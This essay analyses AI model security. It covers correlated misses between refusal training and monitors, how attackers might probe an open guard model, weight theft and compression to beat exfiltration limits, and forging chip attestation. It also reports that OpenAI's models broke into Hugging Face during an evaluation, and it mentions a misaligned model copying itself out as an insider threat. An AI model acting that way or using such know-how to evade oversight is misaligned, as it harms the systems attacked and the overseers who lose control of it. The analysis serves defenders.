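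It would be more important to know how often different layers, such as refusal training and the filter, miss the same request, but the system card doesn't report this. Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of the most dangerous biology requests, and the filter missed 5.2% of its test examples. If these rates applied to the same requests, both layers would fail on 0.3% of them if their misses were independent, but on 2.3% if the misses were correlated with a ρ of 0.39. The separate training should bring the true figure closer to 0.3%, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

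OpenAI could find out fairly easily which estimate is closer by running both layers on the same 1,000 dangerous requests and counting those that get past both. The count would be about 3 under one estimate and about 23 under the other, a difference large enough to see in a test of that size.

Account bans also depend partly on the monitors. OpenAI may review an account more closely when it reaches a risk threshold in the monitoring systems. An input that the monitors miss may add nothing to the account's record, so bans work best against attackers who fail a few times before they succeed.

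An attacker might be able to make some of these failed attempts in private, using gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and that OpenAI describes as similar to its own safety reasoner. OpenAI trained the reasoner specially for its task, so the two models may well miss different inputs. Comparing the inputs they miss would show how much an attacker could learn about the private model from the published one.

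### The monoculture argument

Security experts made a similar argument about Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a region where every farmer grows the same crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* argued that the Slammer and Nimda worms spread so quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

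Geer and colleagues distinguished random faults from attacks, a distinction that also applies to monitors. Spare copies protect a system against random faults, as a second generator does when the first breaks down. But spare copies with the same flaw don't help against an attack that can reach them all, so Geer and colleagues recommended using different kinds of systems to protect against attacks. A column in Communications of the ACM suggested that the case for variety might be even stronger for computers than for living things, because human attackers prefer the system that most people use, while diseases strike at random.

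Critics objected that variety takes extra work. A month before the report came out, Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, wrote that two different systems take an attacker about twice the effort to defeat, but also take the defender about twice the effort to run. Sommerfeld (2003), in *Monoculture*, worried more about different programs sharing the same flaw-prone code than about common standards, and added that the more standards developers have to support, the less time they have to get each one right. A company with two monitors likewise has to divide its experts between them.

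The security specialist Marcus Ranum also rejected the report's argument, and by 2010 the debate had moved somewhat towards the critics. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) observed that much of the original case had rested on Microsoft's poor attitude to security, which had since changed. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, still thought monocultures were dangerous but considered it even more important to protect existing systems.

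Another advantage of a shared monitor is that one repair can protect every product that uses it. Suppose 100 products use one hosted monitor, somebody finds an input that gets past it, and the operator repairs the monitor in three days. The total exposure is 100 × 3 = 300 product-days. Now suppose each product has its own monitor, each monitor misses 5% of harmful inputs, and the misses of every pair of monitors have a correlation ρ of 0.5. An input that gets past one monitor then gets past about 53 of the 100. If each company takes ten days to repair its own monitor, the total exposure is 530 product-days, compared with 300 for the shared monitor.

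With a ρ of 0.1, the same input gets past only about 15 of the monitors, for a total of 150 product-days, so separate monitors do better than a shared one. The monoculture argument therefore depends on how similar the alternatives are and how quickly their owners can repair them. If frontier models are as similar as Hossain and colleagues found, using different ones as monitors would add little protection. A well-staffed company with one shared monitor could easily make up for that lost protection with faster repairs.

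Published guard models don't have the same advantage, because their developer can release a repaired version but can't install it for users. If all 100 companies use the same guard and each takes ten days to install the update, the total is 1,000 product-days, the worst result of all. The developer also doesn't see the inputs to its users' copies, so it may take longer to learn that a repair is needed.

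CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced that year it would add some variety to its monoculture by scrambling Windows Vista's code, so that an attack that worked on one computer would be less likely to work on the next. The developer of a guard model could try something similar by training several versions and giving each customer a different one.

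The gain would depend on how different the versions were. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small judge that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If each monitor missed 5% of harmful inputs, a retrained version would miss about 40% of the inputs that the original missed, and a different model would miss about 28% of them.

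## Leaked and stolen model weights

A monitor can block a request only if the request passes through it. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where their requests never reach the developer's monitors. They can also leave out most of the other safeguards that a jailbreak would have to get past one by one.

### What a copy leaves behind

Most of a hosted model's safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers and OpenAI's safety reasoner, are programs separate from the model, and a thief has no reason to run them. Account bans, usage limits and Anthropic's 30-day customer records don't affect him either, because he has no account. His software also doesn't have to add the text watermark.

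Refusal training changes the weights, so a stolen copy still refuses at first. But anyone who can run the model can also train it further. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), using a single GPU and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of what was then Meta's largest chat model to about 1% on two tests. A thief might not need to retrain the model. In OpenAI's CyberGym test, a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost all its skill once the company turned blocking off.

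Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions where no classifier is triggered. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore get roughly the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved defenders. Those abilities worried US officials enough to force the June 2026 shutdown. Limiting Mythos 5 to a few organisations restricts who can use it but doesn't isolate its weights, which are also on the servers that run Fable 5 for the public.

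### Three kinds of copying

News reports often use "stolen model" for three different things.

| | What the attacker gets | Which safeguards still apply | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The model itself | Only those in the weights, which he can alter | Nothing to the copy |
| Stolen account | Use of the hosted model | Those that apply to that account | Close the account |
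| Distillation | A new model trained on the old one's answers | None on the new model | Stop further copying |

The best-known leak of weights is still that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files spread over BitTorrent, where users copy from each other, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, which could remove individual links but not the copies people already had. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems.

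No leading developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had stolen a model would probably keep quiet about it.

The closest confirmed case is Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Attackers broke in twice in October 2026. Fireworks said the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, describes the incomplete models as the weights of unfinished models. Fireworks hasn't said which models they were or whether anyone could use them. One known customer,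 the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose original weights anyone can download. A thief who steals from such a customer mostly gains the customer's own data and the results of any further training it has done.

Stolen accounts are much more common than stolen weights. In 2026, Google's security company Mandiant responded to several cases in which criminals hijacked a company's access to language models and resold it. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totalled $1 million at some organisations (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). These attacks end when the victim revokes the stolen credentials.

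The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also belongs in this category. Members of a private chat group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from another company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use the model, but nothing published suggests that it copied the weights. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have access too. That is possible, but his only evidence was how easily the chat group had got in.

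In distillation, someone copies a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. MeriTalk reported that in September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way since at least late 2024. Anthropic made similar accusations against seven laboratories, The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

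*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) notes that a distilled model is usually much weaker than the original. The developer can also try to limit the damage, because the copying takes place through its own service. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a distillation attempt, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copy is trained on that model's output.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code shows how the tool works, but it doesn't include the model weights needed to run Claude.

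In July, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an evaluation. Anyone can download the public models on Hugging Face, so there would be no point in stealing one. Secretly altering one would be far more serious, because the altered version would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Hugging Face found no evidence of such tampering.

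### Limiting who can reach the weights

The simplest defence is to give fewer people and programs access to the weights. Suppose 1,000 people can copy them, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them or of losing their credentials to someone who will. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 50 people, it is about 5%.

Requiring two people to approve each copy helps even more. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs. If people fail independently, the chance that both members of a given pair fail in the same year is one in a million, so the total risk is about 0.1%. An attacker who takes over the system that records the approvals can skip them, however many people the rule requires.

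Selling a model widely also makes it harder to keep the number of copies small. Anthropic says customers can use Fable 5 through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If the weights run in several companies' data centres, they are only as safe as the least protected data centre.

### Encrypting checkpoints

OpenAI lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the measures it took to secure GPT-6 Astra, but gives no details. Encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) makes a stolen disk or an intercepted file useless to a thief who doesn't have the key.

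An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. An attacker who controls the server can then copy them from its memory, unless the chip blocks access to them. A thief might also steal the key along with the encrypted file. Changing the key later protects new files, but the thief can still decrypt the stolen one with the old key.

Giving each data centre its own key stops a key stolen in one place from opening files taken from another. But every file decrypts to the same model, so one successful theft is enough to get it, just as each of the 409 DVD player keys opened every disc.

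### Limiting what can leave

Weights are very large compared with the text a model produces, so a company can cap how much data leaves its servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

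A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the company allows 100 GB a day to leave, and a thief manages to use all of it, he needs

2,000 GB / 100 GB per day = 20 days

The limit only slows the theft, which gives the company 20 days to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so the thief completes a theft that takes T days with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 10%, he has a 12% chance of finishing in 20 days (0.9^20). They also assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which would make catching him on day 19 nearly as good as catching him on day one.

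The theft would take less than 20 days if the thief could compress the files first. Companies often run models at half or a quarter of their original size, which would cut the time to 10 or 5 days. Brown and colleagues report compressing a small open model 16-fold with little loss on a general-knowledge test. At that ratio, the theft would take 1.25 days, and the thief's chance of finishing would rise to 88%.

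That is probably too pessimistic for now. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues also compressed a 7-billion-parameter model, though somewhat less heavily, and repaired it with much less training. It scored 48.5% on the same test, compared with about 70% for the original. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but they measured this mostly by how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not by what the model could still do.

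A stricter limit on outgoing data would help, but it must still leave room for the answers sent to customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes of plain text. A limit of 100 GB a day would then cover roughly 3.3 million users. A service with 100 million users would need 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the entire model.

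The company could spread those users over 30 data centres, each with its own limit of 100 GB. A thief who broke into only one would still need 20 days. But if he got into all 30 through a shared flaw, he could take a different part of the model from each and finish in 16 hours.

Compression can also help the defender, because ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. A company can compress its model's answers and lower the limit on outgoing data accordingly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text for the user. The company could then set a very low limit on data leaving the servers that hold the strongest model's weights.

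The defender can also check whether the model would have produced the outgoing answers, which leaves a thief less room to hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes this check to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. None of these measures stops an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### RAND's five levels

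*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND Corporation, ranks security in five levels by the attackers each can stop. AI companies and researchers now commonly use these levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises as follows.

| Level | What the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
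| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks that are untargeted or take moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

A financially motivated criminal group, like the one behind the first Fireworks breach, is an SL3 threat. SL5 is meant for attackers with far more resources. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, which is twenty times what Schneier and his colleague thought it would cost to steal VeriSign's root key.

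The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave is in one building, and a physical limit on its connection caps the data that can leave even if every other defence fails. Staff have to move larger amounts on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

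The draft is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough without government help, and nobody knows whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a determined state. The draft also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves the specific defences to later versions.

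The SL5 network in the draft has no connection to outside networks, and companies would use it to develop, train and run models internally. A model that answers the public over the internet can't stay entirely inside it. The draft therefore suits a secret model that does research for its developer much better than a product like Fable 5, whose weights have to be somewhere customers' requests can reach.

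### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Once someone has a working copy, the cost of running it offers little protection. A 2-terabyte model fits on 15 chips with 141 GB of memory each. At $3 an hour per chip, running it costs $45 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford. The developer's main remaining protection is to control what information the model contains, which it has to do before the theft.

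In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to misuse if its training data contains very little about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a filter first removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter searched for suspicious terms and, in one version, a classifier then checked the documents it found. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

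The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. The researchers then trained the models on text about biological threats, as a thief would. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards added after a model's initial training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted over ten times as long as the best one the researchers tested.

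These results are encouraging, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A well-funded thief could train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show how long the resistance would last. The models could also use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A thief who already has the right documents can get the model's help using them, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

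Filtering can also achieve much less than this. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that their filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful content in the data for its three GPT-5.6 models but still treats all three as highly capable in biology.

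Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills to find flaws for an attacker, and a company that removed all the relevant text would get a model that programs poorly. Filtering might leave a stolen Fable 5 with little knowledge of pathogens, but it would not remove the abilities at issue in the June dispute.

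### Knowledge that the developer can remove

Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest researchers. Anthropic plans to give selected biologists a version of its model without the biology safeguards, which would be pointless if the model had never learned the subject.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model once and get two versions. The developer sets aside some of the model's parameters before training. Training on text labelled as dangerous changes only those parameters. Afterwards, the developer can set them to zero, which removes most of the dangerous knowledge and leaves the rest of the model largely intact.

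The method is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it like any other. With this method, much of what the model learns from a missed document still ends up in the removable part, because related knowledge is already there.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, removing its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when they used an older method that tries to make a finished model forget. The model was tiny by current standards, and the separation might be less clean in a model thousands of times larger, which can combine facts from different subjects.

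If the method works at scale, it would divide the weights into compartments. Most servers would hold only the reduced model, and the complete one would run in a few well-protected places for approved users. Stealing the public version would then not give a thief the restricted one, whereas with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it would. A thief who stole the complete version would still get all of the model's capabilities.

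A developer can also mark the weights so that it can recognise a leaked copy and, as with traitor tracing for disc players, identify the source of the leak. Brown and colleagues consider these forensic watermarks cheap and reasonably robust. Mistral's chief executive said the company's leaked model carried one. Mistral still could not revoke the leaked copy.

### Ageing instead of rotation

A company can't replace stolen weights with new ones, but a stolen model loses its advantage as other models catch up. LLaMA is an extreme example. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released a better successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left little reason to want the leaked files.

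How long the advantage lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about three months on average in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). A year earlier, it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's open-weight models are closing the gap with the United States. But the lag in one ability, such as hacking, can be longer than the average across benchmarks. A thief who takes a model before its release also gets a longer head start.

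If open models lag three months behind the company's model, a limit on outgoing data can be useful just by slowing a theft. Open models will have caught up if the copying takes longer than about 90 days. At 100 GB a day, a thief copies a 2-terabyte model in 20 days and has about 70 days of advantage left. At 10 GB a day, he needs 200 days and gains almost nothing. If he could compress the model 16-fold, the company would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 GB a day to make the copying take 90 days.

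Ageing is still a poor substitute for rotation, because a stolen model can do everything it could on the day of the theft. If it could help someone make a biological weapon then, it still can once every open model can too. The theft matters less by that point only because many other people have the same ability, so the total danger may well have grown. The thief can also improve his copy with further training and better tools.

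Defenders can reduce the harm from cyberattacks by repairing the flaws that the stolen model can find. Stronger hosted models can help them do this, and the outgoing limit gives them a little more time. But the repairs protect only the owners who install them, and installation can take a long time, as it did with the Saflok locks.

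## Attestation keys in server chips

Some server chips can hide a running model's decrypted weights from the rest of the server, including the operating system. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what software they are running, so that someone can check remotely that the protection is on.

An AI developer can use attestation to run its model in another company's data centre without handing over the weights. A chat service can use it to show users that the service's own staff can't read their conversations. According to *πCreds* (2026), many companies now run language models in these protected environments, often with very little loss of speed.

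Some researchers also want governments to use attestation to verify agreements about AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a prohibited computation from a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would sign a certificate confirming which code and data went into a finished model.

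### How a chip proves what it is running

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel sells two kinds, SGX and the newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to AI chips.

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server.

1. The chip computes a short fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the measurement.
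2. The developer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The chip puts this number, the measurement and its firmware version in a report and signs it.
3. The developer checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends at the manufacturer's root key.
4. If the measurement matches the software the developer expects, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

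*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that signing an attestation report on an Intel server involves two keys. Intel certifies a long-term key for each machine. The machine uses that key to certify a second key, which signs the reports.

The developer still has to trust several parties. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists the assumptions, including that nobody kept a copy of the chip's secret during manufacturing and that someone holding the chip can't extract the secret cheaply. A measurement identifies a program without showing that it is safe, so a chat service's users also have to know what the program does. They can check this only if the operator publishes the code.

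### What TEE.fail broke

In October 2025, researchers showed that extracting the secret can be cheap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The second-hand equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system.

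The chips encrypt this traffic, but the same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and work out some of what they stand for.

| Company | Protection | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | SGX and TDX | Extracted the long-term attestation key of a fully updated server |
| AMD | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 chips | Extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine |
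| Nvidia | Confidential Computing | Passed the check while running work on an AI chip without any protection |

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported that the attack defeats the latest protections from all three companies. That is broadly right, but the researchers took an attestation key only from Intel's chips. They got past Nvidia's check by forging the accompanying Intel report and presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. One program they ran this way was a chat interface for a language model, whose users would have seen a valid attestation but had no protection.

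### How far one stolen key reaches

Every Intel server has its own long-term key, but many verifiers (the people or programs that check a report) accept any key that Intel has certified, so the separate keys don't limit a break to one server. An attacker can buy one server, extract its key and use it to sign reports for any number of ordinary computers, a weakness that DVD player keys shared.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key still has to get his victims to connect to a machine he controls, because the key doesn't give him access to other people's servers. This is easy if he runs the service and harder if he has to impersonate a well-known cloud provider. If a developer sends the decryption key for its model weights to one of these machines, revoking the attestation key afterwards won't get the weights back.

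A verifier that accepts every genuine chip also depends on the least trustworthy owner of one. Suppose a million servers have genuine chips, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to someone who extracts its key. The chance that at least one key gets out is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or more than 99.99%. If the verifier accepts only 1,000 listed servers, each with the same risk, the chance falls to about 1%. It should be lower still if those servers are in a guarded data centre.

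An application can also undo the separation between chips by sharing one key among them. Secret, a blockchain network that promises to keep its users' data private, gave all of its validators (the computers that run the network) the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking a single node, without needing an attestation key, and could then read everything the network was meant to keep confidential.

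### Tying a key to an owner

An attestation shows what software a machine is running, but not where the machine is. Since TEE.fail, several projects have tried to add the machine's location.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the owner of a group of servers, such as a cloud provider or a bank, sign a certificate for each chip's unique number. The verifier checks the attestation as usual and then compares the number in the report with the one in the owner's certificate. A key stolen from a server outside the group fails this test, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

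Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), three Intel engineers, published a draft format for it in July. They recommend that endorsements expire quickly, but Intel's software makes them last five years by default. If an owner sells a server at a random point in that period and nobody revokes the endorsement, it stays valid for another two and a half years on average.

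Other designs involve more parties. Rezabek and colleagues link the attestation to a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared list of chips and their locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person, and they must approve its addition by majority vote. This is slower than Sakurai's method, but users don't have to rely on the owner's word alone.

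None of these certificates shows whether somebody extracted a key before the server reached its owner, for instance during shipping. Reports forged with that key would carry a chip number that is on the list. Sakurai suggests that owners reset a machine's attestation secrets when they install it, which some Intel chips allow.

Users also end up having to trust the cloud provider again, which attestation was supposed to make less necessary. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. Their argument is convincing for a large provider as a company, but less so for a technician there who takes a bribe. Attestation still protects against hackers and employees who have only remote access, as long as they can't extract the key through software.

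### What a firmware update can renew

The film studios couldn't send new keys to a disc player after it was sold. AMD avoids this problem by letting each chip compute its own future keys, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

Each chip contains a secret root seed. When the server starts, the chip repeatedly applies a one-way function to the seed, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware versions. In simplified form, version 3's secret is the result after 252 repetitions, and version 5's is the result after 250. Version 5 can compute version 3's secret by applying the function twice more, but version 3 can't reverse the function to compute version 5's. Someone who steals a key through a flaw in version 3 therefore can't forge a report from version 5. Once AMD has fixed the flaw, verifiers can refuse all reports from older versions.

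Attestation has worked in practice as a way to check that a flaw has been repaired. When AMD fixed a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode (the processor's lowest-level software), it told customers they could confirm the fix from a server's attestation report.

The scheme depends on the root seed staying secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that they could use software alone to extract it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With the seed, an attacker can compute the key for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

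AMD replied in April that it didn't think any action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's security bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that firmware has blocked this first step since 2021. That protects an owner who keeps the server updated, but a dishonest owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and forge a report that gives the newest version number.

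Guarding the data centre doesn't fully solve this either, because the attack needs no physical access. A hacker with enough control over a listed server could extract its seed and forge reports with the right chip number. A cautious verifier could stop accepting Milan processors altogether, but this would also exclude their honest owners.

| What the attacker has | Does a firmware update help? | Does revoking the machine's key help? |
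|---|---|---|
| AMD key for one old firmware version | Yes, if verifiers refuse that version | Yes |
| Root seed of a Milan chip | No, he can compute the new key | Yes, if verifiers reject every version of the key |
| A server and equipment to read its memory traffic | No, he can extract the new key too | Only until he extracts a key from another server |

Revocation also requires somebody to notice the theft, and a forged attestation report looks like a genuine one. Sakurai notes that even after someone reports a theft, the manufacturer may take time to revoke the key. An owner can withdraw its own certificate faster.

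The physical weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that no update can change them. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, far less than a large language model needs, and Intel dropped the changing encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

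### When the owner is the adversary

Intel's response to the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Both companies say their memory encryption is meant to stop a thief who removes the memory and reads it later, but not someone who attaches a device to a running server.

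Manufacturers sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes that AMD released in late 2025 for a different problem that it also placed outside its threat model. The difference may be that AMD could fix that one in firmware.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider locks its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users have to trust the place where the machine is.

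The position doesn't work for services that use attestation so that nobody has to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could secretly read other people's trades and profit by trading ahead of them. A similar problem arises when a small company offers private AI chats on servers it owns. Its customers want protection from the company itself, which can open the servers at any time.

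Treaty verification is the hardest case, because the owner may be a government with a strong reason to cheat. An owner's certificate is worthless when the owner is the party under inspection. With one extracted key, a government could sign a false certificate for a prohibited training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes putting AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures that can resist even a state. It also proposes making the devices fully open source, so that rival countries don't have to trust one manufacturer.

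Today's server chips are far from that standard if $1,000 of used equipment can extract a key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-proof chips would take one to five years and rates their feasibility as medium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious and warns of major technical challenges.

### Tracking exported chips

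The United States may soon require a simpler kind of chip verification. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. A June 2026 version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would require exported chips to have a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. In November, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

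Nvidia's industry association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it.

The strictest option in the bill requires chips to signal their location when they come online. One way to check a location is to time a chip's signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. But if a smuggler extracted the chip's key, a cheap computer in an approved country could sign the reply while the chip was in China.

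Separate keys are much more useful here than in ordinary attestation, because the verifier expects an answer from every chip on a list. Each stolen key hides only one chip, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips needs 1,000 keys. Whether this stops him depends on what each extraction costs. If it costs $500 and he makes an extra $10,000 on each smuggled chip, he will pay it. TEE.fail doesn't establish the cost, because it didn't extract a key from an Nvidia chip. The bill also allows other methods, such as inspections, and an inspector can count the chips in a building without relying on their keys.

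Foster wants to go further and plans a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that chips without a valid export licence should not start up. If one government key signed all the licences, it could be a more dangerous secret than any key inside a chip, because a thief who stole it could activate every smuggled chip.

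## Which safeguards fail in part and which fail everywhere at once

The table applies the six measures used for the Saflok hotel locks to the other cases.

| Case | Reach | Cost to find | Cost to reuse | Time to detection | Time to repair | What repair cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD player keys | Every DVD | Taking apart one software player | A free program | Short, because the program was public | Never; attackers had all 409 keys | Films already sold |
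| HDCP master key | Every HDCP device | Keys from about 40 devices, or less | About $200 for a circuit board | Unknown; public in 2010 | Never | Devices already sold |
| Blu-ray processing key | Every Blu-ray and HD DVD disc then on sale | One software player | A published number | Short, because the finder published it | About two months | Discs already sold |
| Text watermark key | All text marked with that key | A break-in, or under $50 to imitate some weak designs | Almost nothing | Possibly never | Short for new text | Doubt about older text |
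| Image watermark (disputed claim) | Possibly every marked image | About 200 generated images | Running a tool | Short, because the developer went public | Unknown | Images already in circulation |
| Nikon Z6III flaw | Every Z6III with a certificate | One photographer, within days | A camera and a prepared file | Eight days after release | Service still off almost a year later | Lost proof for genuine photos |
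| Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Probably every user of the model | Often hours for AISI, with privileged access | Almost nothing | Unknown outside tests | Before launch for the reported ones | Answers already given |
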